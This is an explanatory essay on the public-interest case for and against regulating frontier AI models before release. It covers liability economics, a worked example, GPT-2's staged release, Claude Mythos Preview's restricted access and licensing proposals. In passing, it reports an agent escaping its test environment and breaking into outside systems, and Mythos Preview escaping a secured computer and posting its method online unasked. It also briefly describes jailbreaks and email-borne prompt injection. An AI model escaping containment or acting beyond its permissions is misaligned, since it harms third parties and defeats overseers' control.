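# Public-interest arguments for and against regulating frontier AI models before release

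## What rules before release would require, and the basic case on each side

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and release them to the public, businesses and governments. Until recently, the companies decided the timing themselves. Governments used to learn of a new model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them in advance (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

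A pre-release rule is any legal duty that a developer must meet before making a model available to others, from publishing a document about its safety work to obtaining a licence. Supporters fear that a model could help someone carry out a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of it. They think the public should not have to rely on the developer's own judgement of those risks. Opponents reply that the rules would delay a useful technology and give officials a power they may use badly, in order to address dangers that nobody can yet measure well.

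Political opinion has swung more than once. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, but that the US federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly explored government review of models before release, but settled for a voluntary arrangement in June.

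### What releasing a model means

Developers usually keep a released model on their own computers, and customers send it requests through a website, an app or their own software. This lets the developer watch for abuse, add safeguards later or shut the service down. A developer can also limit access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Alternatively, a developer can publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards.

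Closing a hosted service stops further misuse through that service, but it doesn't recover medical records that users have already stolen or take back instructions they have obtained for making a pathogen. If the developer restricts access to partners, fewer people can misuse the model while the developer learns what it can do. Publishing weights is permanent because the developer has no way to reach the copies.

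How much the ability to withdraw a model matters depends on how people learn about its risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), an economic analysis of when to allow a release, finds that trying a system on a limited group is valuable when uncertainty is high and the developer can still withdraw it. It also cites two results that differ on whether to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about disaster risk as time passes, which is a reason to wait. Gans (2024) assumes that they learn about it through use, in which case reversible adoption can justify spreading the technology faster. The fact that a hosted model can be switched off could therefore reasonably be used to support either waiting or faster adoption.

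### The possible rules, from mildest to strictest

The mildest kind of rule is a disclosure rule, which requires a developer to publish a safety framework, often with sensitive parts removed. The framework sets out which dangers the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six US state bills, the European Union's code of practice and voluntary company commitments. All nine included safety frameworks and some form of risk assessment and mitigation. The modest state bills tended to become law, while the most demanding ones failed.

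A law can go further and set a standard for the precautions themselves. Under a duty of care, the developer must assess the particular model's risk and take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. A regulator or court then decides what counts as reasonable, possibly years later and after the damage is done. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

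Mandatory outside testing would have someone other than the developer test the model, either instead of the developer or as a second examiner. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the European code, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", as quoted by CSIS. Legislators have found this requirement hard to pass. Drafts in California and New York included it at some stage, but the final texts dropped it, though Illinois kept it. Some developers accept a version of the idea. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, asks the US government to create institutions that can evaluate frontier systems. However, unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad result, the developer may release the model anyway.

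Under an emergency power to block, models are released as usual, but a public authority may step in when it sees a serious danger. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that government must keep this power even where approved private bodies check the models, because those bodies may fail.

Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until the authority approves it, much as with a new medicine. If the agency is slow or short of staff, the model stays unreleased, whereas under an emergency power it would reach the public in the meantime. Belfield describes how a government might introduce licensing in stages. Companies first share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies then run tests too, with enough access to the model to do so properly. Eventually a regulator uses the results to decide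 whether to authorise release, a step Belfield calls a "release gate". If the results do not show acceptable safety, the regulator can require more testing, stronger safeguards or further training.

The ordering is rough, because a duty of care backed by enormous damages could burden a developer more than a licence that an agency grants within a week.

### Why a developer might release too soon

The economic case for acting before harm occurs is that the developer collects the revenue from a release, while other people may suffer much of the harm. If a model helps a criminal shut down a power grid, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the company. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the more everyday example of a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial,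 which hurts the accused rather than the buyer. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that it would be hard to hold any one company responsible, and future generations cannot penalise anybody. The paper concludes that AI companies will probably spend too little on preventing such harms.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result by modeling a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI when deployment exposes it to security breaches. Suppose a breach costs the firm L and costs everyone else e times as much. The total damage is (1 + e) × L, but the firm weighs only L, so it may deploy more AI than would be best for society.

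The law usually deals with harm by letting victims sue. If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have the same reason as the public to prevent that harm, and no regulator would be needed. But a company cannot pay more than it has, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of liability, notes that this problem weakens the incentive to take care and also leads people to engage too much in the risky activity.

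### When rules beat lawsuits, and when lawsuits beat rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School named four factors that determine whether a society should control a risk through lawsuits or safety rules: how much the private parties know about the risk compared with the regulator, whether they could pay in full for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits work well when companies understand the danger better than officials do. They work badly when the possible harm exceeds a company's assets or when victims cannot trace it to its source. Shavell thought existing practice broadly fitted this pattern, with courts mainly handling ordinary accidents and regulators directly controlling serious hazards to health or the environment.

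A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the argument into equations. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if an accident happens. Society does best when the company picks the x that makes

x + p(x) × h

as small as possible. Now let y be the company's assets and q the chance that victims sue. A company that fears only lawsuits will instead minimise

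x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) means whichever of the two is smaller. If q is below 1, or y is below h, it spends too little. Once the harm exceeds the assets, making the harm worse changes nothing: a company worth $100 billion takes the same care over a possible loss of $1 trillion as over one of $100 billion.

In the same analysis, regulation has a different weakness: the regulator knows how risk varies across companies in general but not how dangerous each one is, so it sets a single standard suited to the average. Safer companies then take more precautions than they should, and riskier ones take too few. Shavell usually recommends combining regulation with lawsuits. Because lawsuits push the riskier companies beyond the minimum, the regulator can set that minimum lower than it could with regulation alone. Adding the threat of lawsuits to regulation brings no benefit only when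 that threat is very weak.

Frontier AI looks like a case for rules because developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and that harm is difficult to trace. Whether regulators or developers know more about the risks is a harder question. Developers know their own models best, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field, which leaves a regulator unsure what to demand. However, Belfield estimates that oversight could focus on five to ten very large companies worldwide, so an agency could perhaps study each one instead of setting a standard for the average.

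Running costs favour the courts, at least while nothing goes wrong. Shavell points out that a liability system costs money only when harm comes about, whereas regulators must generally do their work more often than that, which for AI would mean examining harmless models too. (Lawsuits are far from cheap once they begin. Several estimates that Shavell cites put the average administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.)

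In the same entry, Shavell identifies a gap in the duty of care. A company that has met the standard owes nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it ignores that harm when deciding how much of the activity to undertake. Shavell mentions research and development as something courts would find hard to include in such a standard. This suggests that a duty of care for AI could make each release more careful but still lead to more releases, or earlier ones, than the public would choose.

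### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to keep the arithmetic easy. A firm has finished a model and would earn $300 million more by releasing it now than by waiting three months. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, of which the firm could pay at most $100 billion. Three months of testing would halve that chance.

To compare the options, multiply the size of each loss by its probability:

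| Invented figures | The firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of harm if released now | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected cost of harm after testing | $50 million | $500 million |
| Saved by waiting | $50 million | $500 million |
| Lost by waiting | $300 million | $300 million, plus what users lose |

Waiting would cost the firm $300 million and save it $50 million, so it releases the model. Even careful managers would make this choice if they counted only the costs to the firm. If victims had only an even chance of suing successfully, the $50 million saving would fall to $25 million. If the firm could pay the full $1 trillion, waiting would save it $500 million, and it would test the model without being required to.

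For society, waiting saves $500 million. If the firm's lost $300 million were the only cost, a rule that forced the firm to wait would leave society $200 million better off. But users would also lose three months of using the model to, for example, work faster, do medical research, or find security flaws before criminals do. If that loss exceeds $200 million, which is an average of $2 each for 100 million users, releasing the model now is better for society too.

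The last row includes all of the firm's $300 million as a loss to society. Some of that money may be business the firm would have won from a rival, in which case the rival keeps it. If all of it were, the delay would be worthwhile unless users lost more than $500 million.

### What the two sides dispute

Both sides can therefore claim in good faith to serve the public interest. Supporters of the rule are concerned about harm to strangers that the firm would never pay for, while opponents are concerned about users, who would also lose out if a release were delayed or blocked, and whose loss would go unreported. The two sides disagree about how large these losses would be.

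The probability of disaster matters most. If it were 1 in 10,000, testing would save society only $50 million, and the delay would be wasteful even if users lost nothing. If it were 1 in 100, testing would save the firm itself $500 million, so it would wait voluntarily. With the other figures held fixed and no loss to users, forcing the firm to wait helps only when the probability is between 6 in 10,000 and 6 in 1,000. Nobody can estimate this probability for a real model with any confidence. Guerreiro and colleagues note that even the field's pioneers disagree, with Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak openly about the threats and Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismissing such worries as overblown.

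This disagreement also weakens the case for relying on lawsuits, apart from the problem of the firm's limited assets. Suppose the firm could pay the whole trillion but its managers put the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000. They would still calculate that testing saves $50 million, and they would release the model. Liability influences a developer only to the extent that the developer expects harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and they show that taxes on harm then fail to produce the best result, because the regulator cannot observe what each developer believes. They propose that the regulator first either allow release or require a trial on a limited number of users, then decide after the trial whether the model may go to everyone or must be withdrawn. Their conclusion has changed since an earlier version. In that version's abstract,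 Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded that regulatory approval or mandatory testing alone was insufficient, and that cheap testing combined with liability came close to the best result even when developers could not pay for all the harm. Both versions support testing, but the case for adding a power to refuse release seems to depend a good deal on how one sets up the problem.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much the testing achieves. If three months of testing cut the danger by a twentieth instead of a half, society would save $50 million, which would not justify the delay. Some problems may also appear only when millions of people use a system in ways that no tester thought of. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes this argument in an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote. He accepts that the risks are real and says the only way to address them is "to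 ship product and learn". His argument is easier to accept for a hosted service than for downloadable weights, and for mistakes that do limited damage while people learn from them.

The harm from delay is no easier to estimate. Users lose little if the previous model does nearly the same job, but a great deal if the new one would have found a flaw in hospital software before an attacker did. A standing rule would also delay every new model. But much of what a firm gains by releasing early may come from getting ahead of its competitors, so the $300 million may overstate what would be lost under a rule that delayed all firms equally.

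Some of those who distrust release rules would rather make liability work better, and insurance is one possible way. An insurer that covers a developer's liability to third parties has its own money at stake, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether such insurers could reduce harm as a regulator is supposed to. Shavell explains that if the insurer can see how careful the company is, it can charge a careless one more, but if it cannot, full cover would remove much of the reason to be careful. Insurers have shown some reluctance so far, and Guerreiro and colleagues mention recent efforts by major ones to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

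For the worst outcomes, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests making companies deposit money before they deploy a system, which is itself a pre-release rule. It models two companies racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. A catastrophe would do each company the same harm whichever of them caused it, so in the model this harm cancels out of the decision to go first. Liability that falls due after an existential disaster cannot help, since "there will be no one alive to pay out". A company that gets its deposit back only once the system has turned out to be safe will wait to deploy until the expected prize is larger.

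Opponents also raise objections that do not depend on the arithmetic. A law that selects models by their training compute may burden harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves and shut out smaller competitors. An agency without enough skilled staff could delay models without making them safer, and officials might block releases for political ends. Users who cannot get a domestic model may turn to a foreign one, perhaps with downloadable weights that no government can recall. Supporters object to stopping at the mildest rules, since a company can publish an excellent safety framework and still release a model that worries its own testers. A rule that applies only at release may also come too late. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI took responsibility for an agent that had escaped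 its test environment during an evaluation and broken into outside companies' systems.

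## Models held back by their own developers: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, because they worried about what other people would do with the models. No law required either company to do so. If developers can be relied on to act this way, a pre-release rule may add little except delay.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

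OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, it could carry on for several paragraphs in fairly convincing English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of 14 February, listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a small version of the model and kept back the full one, along with its dataset and training code. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also knew that other researchers could build the same thing. The hope was that fewer of them would do so at first, and that the field would have time to discuss the consequences. (One of the announcement's authors, Dario Amodei, now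 runs Anthropic.)

At first OpenAI gave no date for publishing the rest. In May it decided to publish larger and larger versions and look for problems between releases, a plan it called staged release.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
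| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the final release the day it happened. The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. The full model was only slightly more convincing than the half-size one that anybody could already download, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it.

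Other partners looked for ways to misuse the model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on ideological texts and got it to write propaganda for four positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the whole release process, reported minimal evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases.

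That finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could not watch what people did with the model once they had downloaded it, and its text was hard to recognise elsewhere. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but in August the company had estimated that a useful detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If GPT-2 had written 1,000 of a million articles, a detector that was 95% accurate on both human and machine writing would flag 950 of the machine-written articles, but also 49,950 that people wrote. A modest propaganda campaign could easily have escaped notice, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

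### The case against withholding GPT-2

Many researchers thought the danger was overstated. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the academic reaction was largely negative, with people saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention.

Hugh Zhang made a more careful argument for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished between technologies that destroy and technologies that deceive. Society can protect itself from the first kind, such as an engineered virus, only by restricting access, but the second kind loses most of its power once the public knows about it. Zhang's example was photo editing, which helped Stalin rewrite history when few people knew that photographs could be altered, but does little harm now that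 everyone knows about Photoshop. Zhang put GPT-2 in the second group and concluded that publishing it would protect people better than hiding it. Zhang also found OpenAI's sample texts too incoherent to be useful to a malicious user, though according to a correction to the article, the unselected samples were better than Zhang had first thought. In a reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

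The harm to research was easier to identify. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists while offering everyone else a bullet-point list of risks. Independent researchers could not check those risks or work on remedies without the model. EFF also feared that corporate laboratories, which already had reasons to keep their work private, would treat OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open copy of GPT-2, said that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

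By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model, but it knew of no public release of a language model of the full size. Some other developers had also adopted the staged approach, including Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI, which both held back their largest versions. This is perhaps the best evidence from 2019 that voluntary restraint can spread. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that staging had achieved much for a model so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a useful precedent. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people in AI governance mostly welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms, even if this model was not especially risky.

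Some critics asked for less than immediate release to everyone. EFF wanted OpenAI to at least give academics the full model. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

In 2026, Anthropic worried that Claude Mythos Preview could be used for hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's 7 April announcement, reports that in a few weeks the model had found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security.

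The model could also turn a flaw into a working attack and combine several such attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic research post, say these abilities concerned the company most. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited known flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, although in a test version of Firefox that lacked some of the real browser's defences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, also includes results on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a general description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of them, against 67% for Opus 4.6.

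The AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version, tested a month later, finished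 the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the skill that lets defenders find and fix software flaws also lets attackers find and exploit them. The company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first.

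### Who received the model, and who did not

Instead, Anthropic gave eleven partners access only for security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, since volunteers maintain much of the software the internet depends on.

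By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Human experts checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious, and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Repairs were much slower. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. This was partly because many reports were recent, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

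Outsiders have had trouble checking such figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected to Anthropic's withholding the details. Mythos did outperform other models in the British test, but that test measured carrying out attacks on a simulated network, a somewhat different skill from finding flaws. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claim of 421 completed fixes with Anthropic's public records and could not make the numbers agree.

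Giving some defenders a head start means that others must wait. Several large American banks soon had the model, but senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters in April that they knew of no European institution that did, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reported that the European Union wanted its banks to be able to test their defences with Mythos, amid concern that American firms would learn of weaknesses first. A small hospital has an even weaker claim on Anthropic's attention than a European bank, but it is still exposed to attack.

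Much of Glasswing's work, however, was on software that everybody shares. When Mozilla used the model to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, it protected everyone who installed the new version. Such fixes do little for a bank's internal software, which outsiders cannot inspect. Volunteer maintainers were already overwhelmed, so letting more people search open-source code might have achieved very little, but companies can repair their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The firms that Anthropic left out of Glasswing therefore still had a weaker tool, though some could probably have put the stronger one to use quickly.

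In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

### Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm

GPT-2 is an obvious comparison for anyone who doubts the warnings about Mythos. OpenAI decided that the full model was too risky to publish, published it nine months later and saw almost no misuse. The episode shows that a developer's list of possible harms is poor evidence on its own. It also suggests that OpenAI could have released the full model sooner, since little happened after it released a version that was nearly as convincing.

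The absence of harm from GPT-2 is weak evidence that later warnings are false, because OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably. The evidence for such warnings has also changed since 2019, when the public had some sample texts and a list of fears. By 2026, software maintainers had confirmed and repaired specific flaws, and a government institute had run tests.

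The arguments against withholding GPT-2 are weaker when applied to Mythos. Zhang's remedy for deceptive technology was to tell everyone about it, but knowing that hackers have a better tool doesn't repair a vulnerable server. OpenAI had compared its decision to responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it. EFF called the comparison useless, because no company could "fix" society's weakness for fake news and waiting would not reduce the risk. The comparison applies almost literally to Mythos, because software makers can issue repairs and each month of delay gives them time to do it. Mythos had no general release in April, so it is unknown whether one would have caused a disaster.

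### Whether voluntary restraint is enough

An advantage of leaving the decision to developers is that they know about their models first and can act quickly. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Within six weeks, the company had measured its abilities, decided against a general release and recruited its partners. A regulator would first have had to learn that the model existed, then find people who could test it.

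Rules written in advance can also fail to cover a danger. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. If a developer's own rules did not require the precaution, a law drafted years earlier by people who knew less about the technology might not have required it either.

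The same footnote can support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking its own policy, and different managers might have done so. A company can also change such a policy whenever it likes. Anthropic adopted a new version in February 2026, the same month it began using Mythos internally. Earlier versions required it to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular "AI Safety Level". Under the new version, the company no longer uses these levels as thresholds and instead assesses risk overall. This may well be an improvement, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it. A legislature can also weaken a law, but it has to do so in public and answer to voters.

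Competition is a more serious difficulty, because one company's restraint helps only until another company catches up. Anthropic expected many developers to have comparable models soon, and wrote that none of them, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI was already close. The AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, had far exceeded the previous trend in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

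So far the nearest competitor has shown some restraint as well. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cites a source saying that OpenAI also planned to offer its similar model only to a small set of companies. But this restraint is fragile. Suppose five developers have such a model and each has a 90% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Real companies watch one another, which could make them all more careful, as happened to some extent in 2019. It could also make them less careful, since they have less reason to wait once one company has released a dangerous model.

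Companies also have reasons to release models that are unrelated to public risk. In a 2022 email to OpenAI's board, made public through a lawsuit and quoted by Willison (2026), Sam Altman proposed publishing a model that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before a competitor did, and argued that it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new ventures to raise money. Companies can also make money while restricting access. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through a platform that it controlled. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* examines that decision alongside the staged release of GPT-2. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. Neither company has yet shown what it would do if restraint meant giving up most of its income for a long time.

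Holding back a release also leaves some risks in place. In an Anthropic test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured computer. The model escaped, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Unauthorized people may also gain access to a restricted model. Anthropic investigated a report that someone had accessed Mythos Preview without permission through one of its suppliers, according to FStech's *European banks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos ‘soon’*.

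The Claude Mythos Preview system card calls it "alarming" that developers appear likely to build superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. Anthropic does not present its own restraint as a substitute for wider rules, and it later made a policy proposal.

### Who should decide what risk the public bears

Many people would object to leaving the release decision to a developer even if it always judged the risks correctly. They think the people who bear a risk should have some say in it, usually through a government that answers to them. A patient whose records a hacker steals never agreed to that risk, and cannot vote out the managers of the company that built the hacker's tool. EFF took a milder form of this position over GPT-2. It doubted that one research organisation could judge its own work objectively, and wanted a wider group of experts to discuss such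 decisions first.

The objection applies to withholding a model as much as to releasing it. When Anthropic chose its partners, it also chose whose systems would be safer once similar models spread. Importance to the world's software is a sensible criterion, but so is a country's need to protect its hospitals. An American company has no special authority to weigh one against the other.

One reply is that companies routinely sell risky products without asking the public, and the law punishes them if they are careless. This argument is weaker when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. Another reply is that the public could have a say without a government approving each release. For example, a law might only require developers to publish their criteria for access and let rejected applicants appeal. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry,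 might eventually take over such large security projects.

Government control does not necessarily give everyone at risk a say either. In June 2026 the US government imposed its own controls on a later version, Mythos 5, and lifted them on 30 June, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Two weeks later, most British banks still had no access. Harriet Rees, who advises the British government on AI in banking, told Reuters that the few exceptions were mainly the British branches of American banks (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). By then Anthropic was coordinating its expansion abroad with the US government, and customers of the other British banks had no vote in Washington either. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for countries to handle such risks together.

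## Licensing models before release, as drugs and aircraft are licensed

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 to take the release decision partly out of developers' hands. His company had released GPT-4 two months earlier. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three rules, and Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as one for whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control, and independent experts to audit the results.

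Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and AI researcher, proposed a safety review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both Marcus and Sam Altman of OpenAI. She thought existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields and that the rules should depend on how people use a model, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, but she also said that regulating by use would be hard because the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. Altman told her that he did not want licences for what models could do then and was thinking of later systems, closer to artificial general intelligence.

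In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law that would have required licences for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition (DailyAI, *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models*, 2023). An independent body would license developers and could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. Congress did not enact the framework. By May 2025, Altman had changed his emphasis, telling senators that the country should "keep doing the things that have worked for so long" (Fortune, 2025).

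### Why rules about use might not be enough

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made a much fuller argument. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. The paper argued that frontier models pose three difficulties that ordinary regulation would not solve.

A developer may not know what its model can do. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more data, more parameters and more training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. But some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly, though other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. A model can also become more capable after release. Users discovered that they got better answers by asking a model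 to reason step by step, and a model with a search engine or a calculator can do things it could not do alone.

Safeguards are also unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around these safeguards, called jailbreaks. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send the owner's private data to the attacker. Harmful requests often look innocent, because a propagandist writing a false story needs much the same help as a company writing an advertisement.

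A model's abilities also spread beyond its developer. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. When Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model that February, people posted them on public websites within about a week. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

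These difficulties are a reply to Montgomery. A bank has a regulator that can set conditions for using AI, but a criminal with a downloaded model does not, and by the time anybody discovers what the model can do it may be too late to restrict it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outside experts, and to repeat a lighter version of the tests afterwards, perhaps every three months. The results would determine how the developer could release the model:

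| Finding | The paper's example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Close monitoring, for perhaps 12 months, and limits on who may receive the weights |
| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
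| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and possibly deletion |

Requiring a licence can stop a developer before it breaks such rules, whereas a fine punishes it afterwards. The paper considered licences for training as well as release, because someone could steal a model before release and the developer's own use of the model, called internal deployment, can also be risky.

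The paper did not recommend introducing licences at once, however. The authors thought that licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules seemed inadequate, and that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They worried that it would concentrate power in the licensed companies, that a government could abuse it, and that companies might move abroad. They also did not know how to decide which models to cover, since nobody could reliably predict before training whether a model would be dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute would be simple, and developers could tell in advance whether it applied to them. But as algorithms improve, models below the threshold become more capable, so they suggested lowering it over time.

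### How regulators approve drugs and aircraft

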